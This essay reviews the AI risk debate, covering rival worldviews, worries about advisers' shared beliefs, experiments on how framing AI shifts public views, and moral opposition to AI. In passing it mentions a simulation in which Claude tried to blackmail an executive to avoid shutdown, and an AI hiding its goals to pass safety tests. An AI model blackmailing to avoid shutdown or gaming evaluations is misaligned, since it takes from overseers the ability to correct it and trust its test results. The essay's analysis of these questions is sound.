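Samuel compares the debate to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. Yudkowsky and Soares's book seemed convincing until Samuel turned to the people who see AI as a normal technology, who also seemed convincing. Samuel found it hard to consider both views at once and concluded that they were two worldviews, in which assumptions, evidence, predictions and values depend on each other so closely that a flaw in any of them is hard to spot.

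Both sides of the AI risk debate argue partly from a broad worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI as Normal Technology* that they are "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* forecasters reply that their strongest response is their "entire corpus". They also dispute six of Narayanan and Kapoor's specific claims, including that people can keep AI safe by controlling it without also aligning it.

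People can break a worldview into separate claims and questions. A review in Lawfare reduces Yudkowsky and Soares's case to three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* traces their policies to particular beliefs. One is that the danger will come from a single AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. Another is that this AI will improve its own code so much that its computing power hardly matters. A legal limit of eight advanced chips makes more sense if you believe that. Someone who rejects either belief can still worry about AI but want much milder rules.

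In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball thinks the real answer to warnings of extinction concerns the framing rather than the probabilities. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and profited from old stories about intelligent machines. This may explain why people take a 10% estimate of extinction seriously, but it doesn't show whether 10% is too high.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic research on existential risk from AI. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and narrowed the 233 publications they found to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper. Many of the papers treat AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable proportion bring in consciousness or self-awareness, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Estimates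 of probabilities and dates are very common. One author argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money and politics that any such AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible scenarios that policymakers should prioritize.

The review shows that much of this research has gaps, but a conclusion can be true even if people argue for it badly. The assumption about consciousness is easy to drop, because a machine could pursue a goal and resist being shut down without feeling anything. Leaving out limits on chips and money matters more, because a shortage of either could slow AI down and give people time to correct it. The reviewers set out to find omissions and rarely say how many papers share a fault, so it's hard to tell how common each one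 is. They also say they missed work published elsewhere, which in this field includes many of the best-known books and essays.

### Calling AI "just engineering"

Bareis and colleagues offer a checklist for judging claims about existential risk, with questions about whether the writer explains what the predicted AI would depend on and whether the writer stands to gain from the attention. These questions are also worth asking of people who say that AI is just engineering. Engineered products can be dangerous, and two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in the air. If the danger from AI is an engineering problem, people know what sort of work might reduce it, but they still have to do the work. METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models couldn't do enough harm, and calling the models machines instead of gods would not make their safeguards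 stronger.

Confidence in engineering can also become impossible to test. If people treat a year without accidents as evidence that AI is safe, and an accident as evidence that developers are learning, then nothing could count against that confidence. Developers can avoid this by naming in advance a test result that would stop them from releasing the next model.

### Urgency, and who advises governments

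People who accept the objection, as Thelot does, tend to find the danger less urgent. But if someone starts with Alexander's lower estimate, a 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and divides it by ten because the arguments are so hard to test, the remaining 2% is still alarming. The size of the estimate may matter more for the choice of safeguards. To someone who accepts Yudkowsky's 99.5%, testing and monitoring look almost pointless and a ban looks like the only hope. At 2%, a person might think a ban gives up too much, but still want testing, containment and a pause whenever the safeguards fall behind.

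May's essay in Canopy Forum is more about who advises governments on the fear of AI than about whether the fear is justified. May uses a test from a 1979 US court case about Transcendental Meditation, in which a judge proposed three signs of a religion: it deals with ultimate questions, offers a comprehensive set of answers, and has outward features such as rituals or clergy. May applies these to the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, and to effective altruism, an overlapping movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists believe that the world is a computer simulation, their movement has its own canon of books, and some pledge a tenth of their income, like a tithe. May admits that the outward features are the weakest match.

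May warns of "religious regulatory capture", in which the same community could supply the experts who cite one another, run the conferences, sit on company boards and advise officials, without the public knowing that they share a creed. For example, a *New York Times* podcast introduced Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as an AI researcher and didn't mention his involvement in effective altruism. May wants officials to know what such experts believe, not to ignore them, in the same way that officials who heard proposals from Quakers during the Cold War knew that Quakers were pacifists.

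The legal test for religion is a poor guide to whether these beliefs are true. American courts define religion broadly because they have to decide who can claim religious freedom and what the state may not promote. The Supreme Court has allowed even atheists to count as religious objectors to war. May's version of the test also relies on beliefs that the argument about AI doesn't need, since someone can worry that a model will get around its monitor without thinking that the world is a simulation.

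The concern about capture is reasonable with or without the comparison to religion. If most of a government's advisers share friends, funders and assumptions, officials should know this and also consult people outside that group, whether the advisers expect AI to kill everyone or make everyone rich. May appeals to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that laws need reasons that citizens of different faiths can share. A failure rate that outsiders can check meets that standard, even if an effective altruist measured it.

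May also worries that people who see AI as a god or a devil will overlook the harm it does now, including environmental damage, lost jobs and the low-paid work of sorting through disturbing material. Officials have limited time, so focusing on extinction does take attention away from these harms, but how much depends on the remedy. A ban on superintelligence would do little for those workers. A law that made developers pay for the damage their systems cause would give them a reason to prevent small harms and most large ones, though it couldn't be enforced after an extinction.

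## Do people judge safeguards differently when AI is described differently?

May assumes that people who picture AI as a god or a devil will worry about different things from people who don't. Even if they do, the picture may not be the cause, because someone who already fears AI is more likely to choose frightening words for it. To test whether the description itself affects people's views, researchers randomly assign people different descriptions of AI and compare their answers.

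### Crime as a beast or a virus

Much of the belief in the power of metaphors comes from the 2011 crime study mentioned earlier, *Metaphors We Think With*, by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky. In their first experiment, people read a short report on rising crime in the imaginary city of Addison. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both groups saw the same statistics. About 75% of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of the "virus" group, who more often suggested social reforms. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most people pointed to the statistics as the reason for their answer.

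The crime result has been hard to reproduce, so we can't assume that calling AI a god instead of a machine would have as large an effect. In 2014 Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers published four follow-up experiments, which added a version of the report with no metaphor. They found no difference between the effects of the beast, virus and plain versions. Reading any of the three made people more favorable to enforcement.

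Thibodeau and Boroditsky answered in 2015 with two new experiments in which the metaphors still had an effect. They also found that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, and argued that researchers need up-to-date measures of it. Even on their account, the effect depends on the exact materials and on what people already think, so the 19-point gap is weak evidence of how large an effect to expect for AI.

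### Human words for a machine

The closest equivalent for AI is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The study tested anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as having human traits such as thoughts or desires. Critics often blame it for exaggerating both fear of AI and trust in it.

Hou and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Everyone answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered more questions. Of the five groups, two read neutral explanations of language models and two read neutral explanations of recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products.

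For each technology, one group read an anthropomorphic version and the other a plain one. The researchers wrote the plain versions by replacing verbs that suggest a human mind and describing AI as a tool that people use. For example, "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content". A sentence about how models "think and make the decisions they do" became one about "the mechanisms behind them". The edits mostly changed only the wording, but some also changed the information. The plain version says companies use recommendation systems to influence what people buy, whereas the anthropomorphic version says the systems themselves influence it.

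Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the observed answers would be if there were an effect than if there were none, or the reverse. They treat a factor below 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

With both technologies combined, the answers about safety testing were about 8 times more likely if the wording made no difference than if it did, and the answers about losing control of AI were about 7 times more likely. Anthropomorphic wording also didn't lead people to blame the AI instead of its developer when something went wrong. The evidence favored no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will become as good as human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence was weaker. It was barely moderate for safety testing (3.1) and inconclusive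 for loss of control (1.9).

These factors depend on how large an effect Hou and colleagues thought plausible, which was around half a point on a five-point scale. When they halved that, the result on safety testing for language models became inconclusive too (1.7). The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of wording, but it could easily have missed a small one. It also tested a single reading session, and people who meet this language every day might respond differently.

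### What warnings of catastrophe changed

The fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about the dangers of AI: a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper report on the fears of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down.

Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of 36.87 in favor of a real change. Their view of AI's effect on society also became more negative, by 0.40 points, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. The result for loss of control was inconclusive.

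That last result is surprising, since the articles had a lot to say about loss of control. The likely explanation is that the questions changed. Before reading, people were asked whether they agreed with statements such as that AI can influence people's opinions, which few would dispute. Afterwards, one of the statements was that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, and it fell least among those who had read the warnings:

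| What people read | Change in confidence in safety testing | Change in agreement that people may lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Warnings of catastrophe | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The questions about testing also changed. The first set asked, for example, whether testing can prevent hacking, and the second asked whether it can prevent unexpected outcomes. A change within one group could therefore come from the articles, the new questions, or both. All five groups got the same new questions, so comparing groups gives a better estimate of the articles' effect. Compared with the two groups that read about language models, the warned group lost about half a point of confidence in testing and became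 about 0.2 points more inclined to think people may lose control. Both figures are rough, because the warned group was small and Hou and colleagues didn't test these differences statistically.

The articles gave readers a good reason to doubt tests, so the drop in confidence probably wasn't due to frightening words alone. One article explained that an AI might hide its goals to pass a safety evaluation, and compared this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

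The articles compared AI to nuclear weapons and to disloyal employees, but never to a god. The survey also had no question about a pause or a ban. People who lost confidence in testing might have wanted stronger measures, or decided that no safeguard would work.

After reading the warnings, people also used more anthropomorphic language when they described a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own rule. If the result is real, alarming information about AI may lead people to talk about it as if it were a person. Fear and anthropomorphic language would then often appear together, even if the language didn't cause the fear.

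### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

The largest experiments on warnings directly address May's concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

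The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that rise was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than existential ones. The main sign that the headlines might distract people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where people who read about existential risk rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, didn't reproduce it.

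But May's concern was partly about officials, who weren't the people in these experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly says that the result counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open whether warnings redirect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Some campaigners think warnings of extinction are a poor way to get the public involved. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of messages on 1,063 people to argue that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. The paper describes this change of message as reframing, but unemployment and extinction are different dangers, so a person could respond differently to each message without being swayed by the wording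 of either.

### A more intelligent or more independent AI

People usually imagine a god as extremely intelligent and as having a will of its own. Two sets of experiments varied these traits separately.

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with about 3,900 participants in all. In one of the first, 331 people read either optimistic or pessimistic expert accounts of how intelligent AI would become. Those who read the optimistic account expected future AI to be more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

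People may have taken "intelligent" to include being wise or considerate, so Myers and Everett told participants in later studies that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were. In one of these studies, 362 people in Britain read about a breakthrough that greatly increased the intelligence of either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, and rated Tom or the AI before and after it. Trust in the AI rose by 1.05 standard deviations, while trust in Tom hardly changed. The rise is very large by the usual standards of psychology, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. People also rated the AI as more motivated to help others and avoid harm, by 1.07 standard deviations.

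Asking people to rate the same AI twice may exaggerate the effect, because it suggests that something should have changed. But people also trusted the more intelligent AI more in a study where each person read only one description. The results on danger were mixed. The breakthrough made OmegaAI seem slightly less dangerous in the study just described. More intelligent AI seemed more dangerous in some of the early studies, while intelligence made no difference in others.

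This is roughly the opposite of deep atheism, which holds that intelligence does nothing to improve an agent's goals. Myers and Everett point out that today's more capable models tend to match human moral judgments better, but largely because developers work hard to train them that way. Someone who attributes the match to intelligence may see little need for that training. The studies didn't measure views on safeguards, so this is a guess, but they suggest that describing AI as vastly intelligent could make people less cautious about it.

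*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) came closer to asking about safeguards. Its four experiments, with 2,702 Americans, described an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the first experiment, 254 people read either that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals or that it could do neither. The independent Corion, for example, turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, then decided to read about the wind instead of doing calculations.

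People who read about the independent version rated AI in general as 0.28 standard deviations more harmful, but they were no more likely to support bans on advanced AI. In the two larger experiments that varied independence, perceived harm also rose slightly and support for bans did not change.

People who think AI is harmful tend to support bans, with correlations of about 0.5 in these experiments. If that link were causal, raising perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations would raise support for bans by only about 0.14. The first experiment found a difference of 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance with 254 people. But the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, found almost no difference. The questions may also have matched the story poorly, since one asked about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and the story was about an office assistant that reads about the wind.

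Pauketat and colleagues also varied whether Corion was described as sentient, or able to sense and feel. Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans by 0.30 standard deviations in the second experiment, lowered it slightly in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Because the results differed, any one experiment alone could have given a misleading picture of how people react to sentient AI.

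### Moral arguments for AI in medicine

Descriptions can also appeal to different values. Earlier research found that conservatives were more willing to support universal health insurance when the argument for it was about reducing the number of infected people rather than about fairness. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, tried the same approach with AI in healthcare, which conservatives tended to view less favorably than liberals did.

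In the first study, 400 Americans read either that AI would reduce disease and infection or that it would give people more equal access to good care. The disease argument didn't increase support among conservatives, though only 54 participants counted as conservative. Liberals who read it were less supportive than liberals who read about equal access, by about half a standard deviation.

Castelo and Ward then recruited 200 conservatives and strengthened the argument. The first text presented medical AI as a way to reduce disease, as part of an American tradition of innovation and as a patriotic duty. The second appealed to fairness and care. Among the 188 people in the analysis, average support was 6.23 after the first text and 6.26 after the second, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. Which text people read also made no difference to their trust in medical AI or to how risky they thought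 it was.

One possible reason is that the conservatives were worried about risk. In Castelo and Ward's earlier studies, people who were more conservative thought AI was riskier for driving a car but not for recommending music, and this perceived risk largely explained their lower trust. Neither text was meant to show that medical AI was less risky. Castelo and Ward suggest that the arguments might have worked better coming from a trusted conservative source, and conservatives may also have distrusted the companies that make AI.

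These texts recommended AI for its results, so they didn't use the moral framing in the strict sense. Castelo and Ward didn't test how people respond to being told that AI is wrong in itself. People who already believe that may be harder to persuade than people who are worried about risk.

### Nobody seems to have tested "god" against "machine"

No published experiment appears to have described the same AI as a god to some people and as an engineered machine to others, then asked both groups about safeguards. Cheng and colleagues come closest to studying the word "god", but their respondents chose the word themselves, so it may have expressed their trust in AI without causing it.

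The existing experiments don't show which way the effect would go. If "god" suggests great intelligence, people may expect the AI to be good and see less need for an off switch. If it suggests something nobody can control, they may think an off switch is needed but won't work. Either way they would rate the switch as less valuable, so researchers would have to ask participants separately whether the switch would work and whether it is likely to be needed.

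It would also need a third group that read a plain description, as in the follow-up to the crime study. Otherwise, a difference between responses to "god" and "machine" could mean that "god" alarms people or that "machine" reassures them.

The experiment would probably have to be large, because the one close test of wording found little or no effect. By a standard rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 400 people in each group. A difference of 0.1 requires about 1,600 in each, or 4,800 across three groups, the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment.

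## Does proof of safety persuade people who think AI is morally wrong?

The experiments on wording and warnings mostly measured how dangerous or useful people thought AI was, but some objections to AI don't depend on its danger or usefulness. If Leila thinks it's wrong to create a thinking being in order to own it, a flawless record in safety tests doesn't address her objection.

Psychologists call a belief like Leila's a moral conviction, meaning she sees something as fundamentally right or wrong, not just unwise or unpleasant. No published study appears to have shown people with such convictions real proof that an advanced AI system is safe, partly because nobody has that proof. Researchers have instead asked opponents of AI whether proof would change their minds, and most say it wouldn't.

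Leila is easy to confuse with people who only demand a very low risk. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Ruth thinks a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a year of the system's benefits would be good, so she will accept the system once the annual risk falls below 1 in a million. Owen would accept it only if there were no risk. Leila would object even at zero risk. All three would say no if a pollster asked whether to build the system today.

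### Values that people refuse to trade

Many moral convictions protect what the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls sacred values, which a community considers too important to weigh against ordinary goods such as money. Sacred values needn't be religious. Common examples are human life, justice and love.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* that people are outraged when someone puts a price on a sacred value. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a young boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. They condemned a director who kept the money, and they thought less of one who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who saved him at once, as if it were wrong even to consider the trade.

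Safety engineers weigh trade-offs as part of their job. Someone who thinks a sacred value is at stake may see a more careful safety case only as longer deliberation about whether to trade that value away.

Tetlock also tried to find out whether people's stated reasons were their real ones. According to Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*, about 90% of the people he surveyed opposed markets in human organs and in babies for adoption. Their main complaints were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that desperate people would sell them, and that there might be other solutions. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income, and that every other method had failed. About 60% were still opposed. At least a third of the opponents had therefore changed their minds once their practical objections were removed, so not everyone who opposes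 such a market is immovable.

Offering a benefit can strengthen moral opposition. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study in which Iranians read about a deal over their country's nuclear program. Those who regarded the program as a sacred value were angrier and less supportive when the deal included $40 billion for Iran. An AI company that answers a moral objection by promising to make everyone rich might get the same reaction.

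Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a trade they would otherwise find outrageous if someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. A developer might therefore persuade more people by talking about the children AI-designed drugs could save than by talking about economic growth. This is a guess, and Castelo and Ward's experiment casts doubt on it, because appeals to patriotism and fairness had no detectable effect on how conservatives felt about medical AI.

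### Asking people to suppose that AI is safe

The most direct evidence about AI comes from four studies in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 preprint by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and five other psychologists. They first looked for moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. AI headlines were roughly as moralized as those about genetically modified food and vaccines. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), AI ranked above both, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

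Headlines show how journalists write, so the next studies asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of people opposed a given use outright. Most of these opponents met three criteria that psychologists had already applied to other technologies:

- Consequence insensitivity: they would hold to their judgement even if the technology proved safe and beneficial.
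- Quantity insensitivity: they think a small amount of it is as wrong as a large amount.
- Universalism: they think it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it.

In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) give the wording they used to measure the same three things in Germany. They asked opponents of engineered crops whether they agreed that the crops should be prohibited "regardless of how great the benefits and how small the risks". Ruth should disagree with the equivalent statement about AI, because a small enough risk would satisfy her, whereas Leila should agree.

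Most Americans, then, didn't oppose even the use of AI they disliked most. If just over half of the opponents were insensitive to consequences, that group would make up around 3% of the public for the least unpopular use and 22% for the most unpopular. The share of opponents who were insensitive also varied by use. In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for the fourth use, apparently chatbots.

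Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that a single underlying score best explained people's answers about all the uses. Someone who condemned AI art, for example, also tended to condemn AI legal tools. The researchers take this as evidence that people have a general moral feeling about AI rather than weighing the risks and benefits of each use separately. That is plausible, but a general distrust of AI companies would produce the same pattern.

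To see whether these answers predicted behavior, the researchers invited people from two of the surveys back 75 and 573 days later to do a task in which using AI was to their advantage. Each additional standard deviation on the earlier moralization score was associated with 42% less use of AI. This is some evidence that the survey answers reflected how people would act. It doesn't show that moral conviction caused the difference, since people who had never found AI useful might both score high and avoid it.

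### How absolute is absolute?

People who thought AI was morally wrong usually gave practical reasons for opposing it. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution, someone who gives three reasons, each of which "dissolves under mild scrutiny", is probably expressing a feeling rather than reasoning.

That is sometimes true, but there are other explanations. A person may have a fourth reason, or may give practical reasons because they expect a listener with different moral views to accept those reasons, which is what Rawls wanted citizens to do. People may also struggle to suppose that AI has been proved safe. They may wonder who proved it, and answer with a real AI company in mind.

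The German results also suggest that these questions may overstate how firm people's opposition is. In the survey by Jauernig and colleagues, 76% of the 636 respondents were opponents, and they agreed on average with 2.29 of the three absolute statements. Even those who were only moderately opposed agreed with 1.97 on average. It would be odd to oppose a crop only moderately yet want it banned however much good it did, so some of them may have agreed just to show that they disliked it.

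Supporters of the crops agreed, on average, with 1.42 of three matching statements, one of which said the crops should be allowed however great the risks and however small the benefits. Opponents were more absolute, but supporters also endorsed claims that no evidence could change. Supporters have used strong language too. More than a hundred Nobel laureates signed a letter that described Greenpeace's campaign against golden rice, a crop engineered to provide vitamin A, as a "crime against humanity".

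Jauernig and colleagues also asked whether it was acceptable to divert a train so that it killed one worker instead of five. About 67% of opponents said yes, compared with 79% of supporters. Most opponents were willing to weigh some lives against others, which suggests that people can reject one act absolutely and still consider consequences when judging others. Opponents did as well as supporters on a short set of reasoning puzzles and rated religion as slightly less important in their lives.

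Jauernig and colleagues took their three statements from earlier research, including a 2016 American survey by Scott, Inbar and Rozin, *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*. It found that 64% of people opposed genetically modified food and that 71% of those opponents wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These opponents were also more easily disgusted than other people. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) found that a kind of fear, the tendency to feel creeped out by slightly strange things, predicted opposition better than disgust did.

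If absolute opposition to AI has a similar source, some of it may fade as AI becomes familiar. People with more experience of AI tend to find it more acceptable, though this may be because people who accept AI use it more. People who object to AI on moral grounds also avoid it, so they would be the last to get used to it.

### What exactly do people think is wrong?

A moral objection may cover all AI or only one thing AI does. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. They measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Participants also rated how appropriate six military uses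 of AI were, from finding supply routes on satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

Principled opposition was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system, the least popular use in every country. People can therefore firmly believe that a machine shouldn't decide to kill and still accept the use of one to read maps.

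Even for the autonomous system, the belief that AI benefits society predicted people's answers about four times as strongly as principled opposition did. People who considered AI riskier were slightly more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they didn't want their country to be without something so powerful. The three statements also don't specify that the weapons work perfectly, so someone could agree with all of them because autonomous weapons make mistakes.

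Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, separate two questions: whether people hold their view as a moral conviction, and whether it concerns the weapon itself or what the weapon does. One person may be morally certain that autonomous weapons are wrong because they kill civilians, and another because a machine is doing the killing. Evidence that the weapons spare civilians should matter a great deal to the first person. In two American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Moral convictions are therefore sometimes sensitive to consequences.

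*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of uses. Its 589 American participants each rated 12 of 100 things people might do with or to an AI. They marked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Thanking an AI assistant was rated most acceptable, at 6.01, and letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was rated least acceptable, at 1.31.

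The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between the 100 items. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%, so proving that something is safe and useful would not address everything people care about. For instance, 97% of raters considered a romantic relationship with a robot unnatural.

A rough calculation suggests that proof of safety might make AI control of a nuclear launch more acceptable, but not enough to bring its rating up to the neutral point of 4. About 94% of raters called this use risky. In the model for uses by organizations, acceptability is 1.64 points lower if everyone calls a use risky than if nobody does. Removing all the perceived risk would therefore raise the rating by 0.94 × 1.64, or about 1.5 points, to 2.9. If everyone also came to think the use beneficial, up from 8%, the rating would rise by roughly another point to 3.8, still just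 below neutral.

This calculation assumes that changing people's minds about one item would have the same effect as the existing differences between items, which nobody has tested. The 91.4% also describes averages, and individuals vary much more. The same people rated both the qualities and the acceptability, so someone who disliked a use might have ticked "dishonest" for that reason. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this by giving equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation.

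### From AI art to extinction

None of these studies asked about superintelligence. Moral disapproval of AI art is weak evidence about how people would react to proof that a superintelligence was safe, because nobody expects AI art to cause extinction. People who oppose superintelligence because it might cause extinction are worried about its consequences, and proof of safety is what they are asking for.

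Some calls for a ban include conditions for lifting it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Leila could sign the statement as a second-best option, but its position is closer to Ruth's.

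The single score that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found suggests that people who moralize everyday AI would also moralize superintelligence. The results on military AI suggest otherwise, since principled opposition there applied mainly to one use. Researchers could settle this by surveying opponents of superintelligence and asking whether they would still object if the risk of extinction were zero.

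### Is it a mistake to ignore the results?

Michael Inzlicht, one of the preprint's co-authors, thinks people should moralize as little as possible and adjust their moral views in response to evidence. He points out that large majorities in many societies have considered homosexuality an abomination. Someone who holds that view as an absolute rule won't give it up after learning that homosexuality harms nobody.

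In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello wants critics to take part in decisions about AI without dropping their moral views. She thinks it is harder to keep them involved than to get AI's champions to build responsibly. Her studies didn't measure how willing companies are to listen, so they don't support that comparison. But she makes a good point that AI companies have plenty of money and lobbyists, and that officials can easily ignore a critic whose facts are wrong. In a later essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she accepts that an absolute rule about AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works.

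Others hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and nearly everyone believes this about something. Bet On It calls many popular taboos silly and defends markets in organs, but says that murdering innocent people for their organs is wrong even if it would save many lives, and that no argument about trade-offs will change that. Absolute convictions also have a better record than Inzlicht's example suggests. Many abolitionists, for example, refused to let evidence about the profits of slavery decide whether it should continue.

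A fixed rule can also protect people from bad evidence, because someone who would give up any principle after reading an impressive enough report can be misled by whoever writes it. Most of what outsiders know about the safety of advanced AI comes from the companies that sell it, and METR's reviewers weren't confident that one company's methods would detect a growing danger.

Refusing a technology has consequences too. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* attributes the power of sacred values to their sparing people the hardest part of a decision, which is making trade-offs. But the trade-offs remain. If an AI system would have found a cure, people will die because of a rule against using it, even if nobody ever learns who they were.

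Some people justify absolute rules by appealing to public opinion, which is a shaky basis. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that Human Rights Watch wanted autonomous weapons banned regardless of their benefits, because so many people are repulsed by the idea of machines deciding to kill. The group cited a clause in the laws of war that appeals to the "requirements of the public conscience". Yet when Jungherr and colleagues asked about a fully autonomous defense system, average support was above the midpoint of the scale in eight of the nine countries. Support might have been lower for a system built to attack, but people who think such weapons are inherently wrong would make a stronger case by explaining why than by citing public opinion.

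An absolute rule is easier to defend when it specifies what makes the act wrong. "No machine may kill without a human decision" identifies the wrong as the missing human decision, so people can check whether a given weapon breaks the rule. "AI is wrong" gives no reason, and it covers both a chatbot and a legal tool, which may have little in common. A person with a specific rule can also respond to evidence without giving the rule up. Someone who thinks AI art is theft should care whether the artists agreed to let a company train on their work, and Leila should care whether a system can think or feel. They need different facts from the ones in a safety report.

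### Which of the six measures could satisfy them?

Any of the six measures, alone or combined, could satisfy people who object to superintelligence only because of its risks, provided the remaining risk is low enough. Ruth would support a ban today and drop it once testing and containment had brought the risk below her limit.

People who think it wrong to build superintelligence at all can accept fewer safeguards. Testing before release comes too late for them, because a company has to build the system to test it. Containment and training in good values also come too late, and to Leila these may even add to the wrong, since they mean confining a thinking being and teaching it to accept correction. Few Americans seem to share that worry. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing scored 5.24 out of 7, well on the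 acceptable side. An absolute opponent can support resilience measures, such as hospitals keeping paper records, because they don't require anyone to build a superintelligence, but they wouldn't stop anyone from building one.

That leaves bans and pauses, since even a pause prevents the act for a time. Some bans wouldn't be enough either. Someone who thinks building one superintelligence is as wrong as building many won't be content with a law that licenses three laboratories to do it and forbids everyone else. Someone who thinks it would be wrong in any country will want an international ban, even if a national one would keep their own country safe.

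Narrower objections are easier to meet. If someone objects only to machines that kill without human approval, requiring a person to approve each strike meets the objection, as long as that person has the time and information to refuse. Nobody has to prove that the weapon rarely fails. Similarly, training a model to be honest might satisfy someone who objects that AI deceives people.

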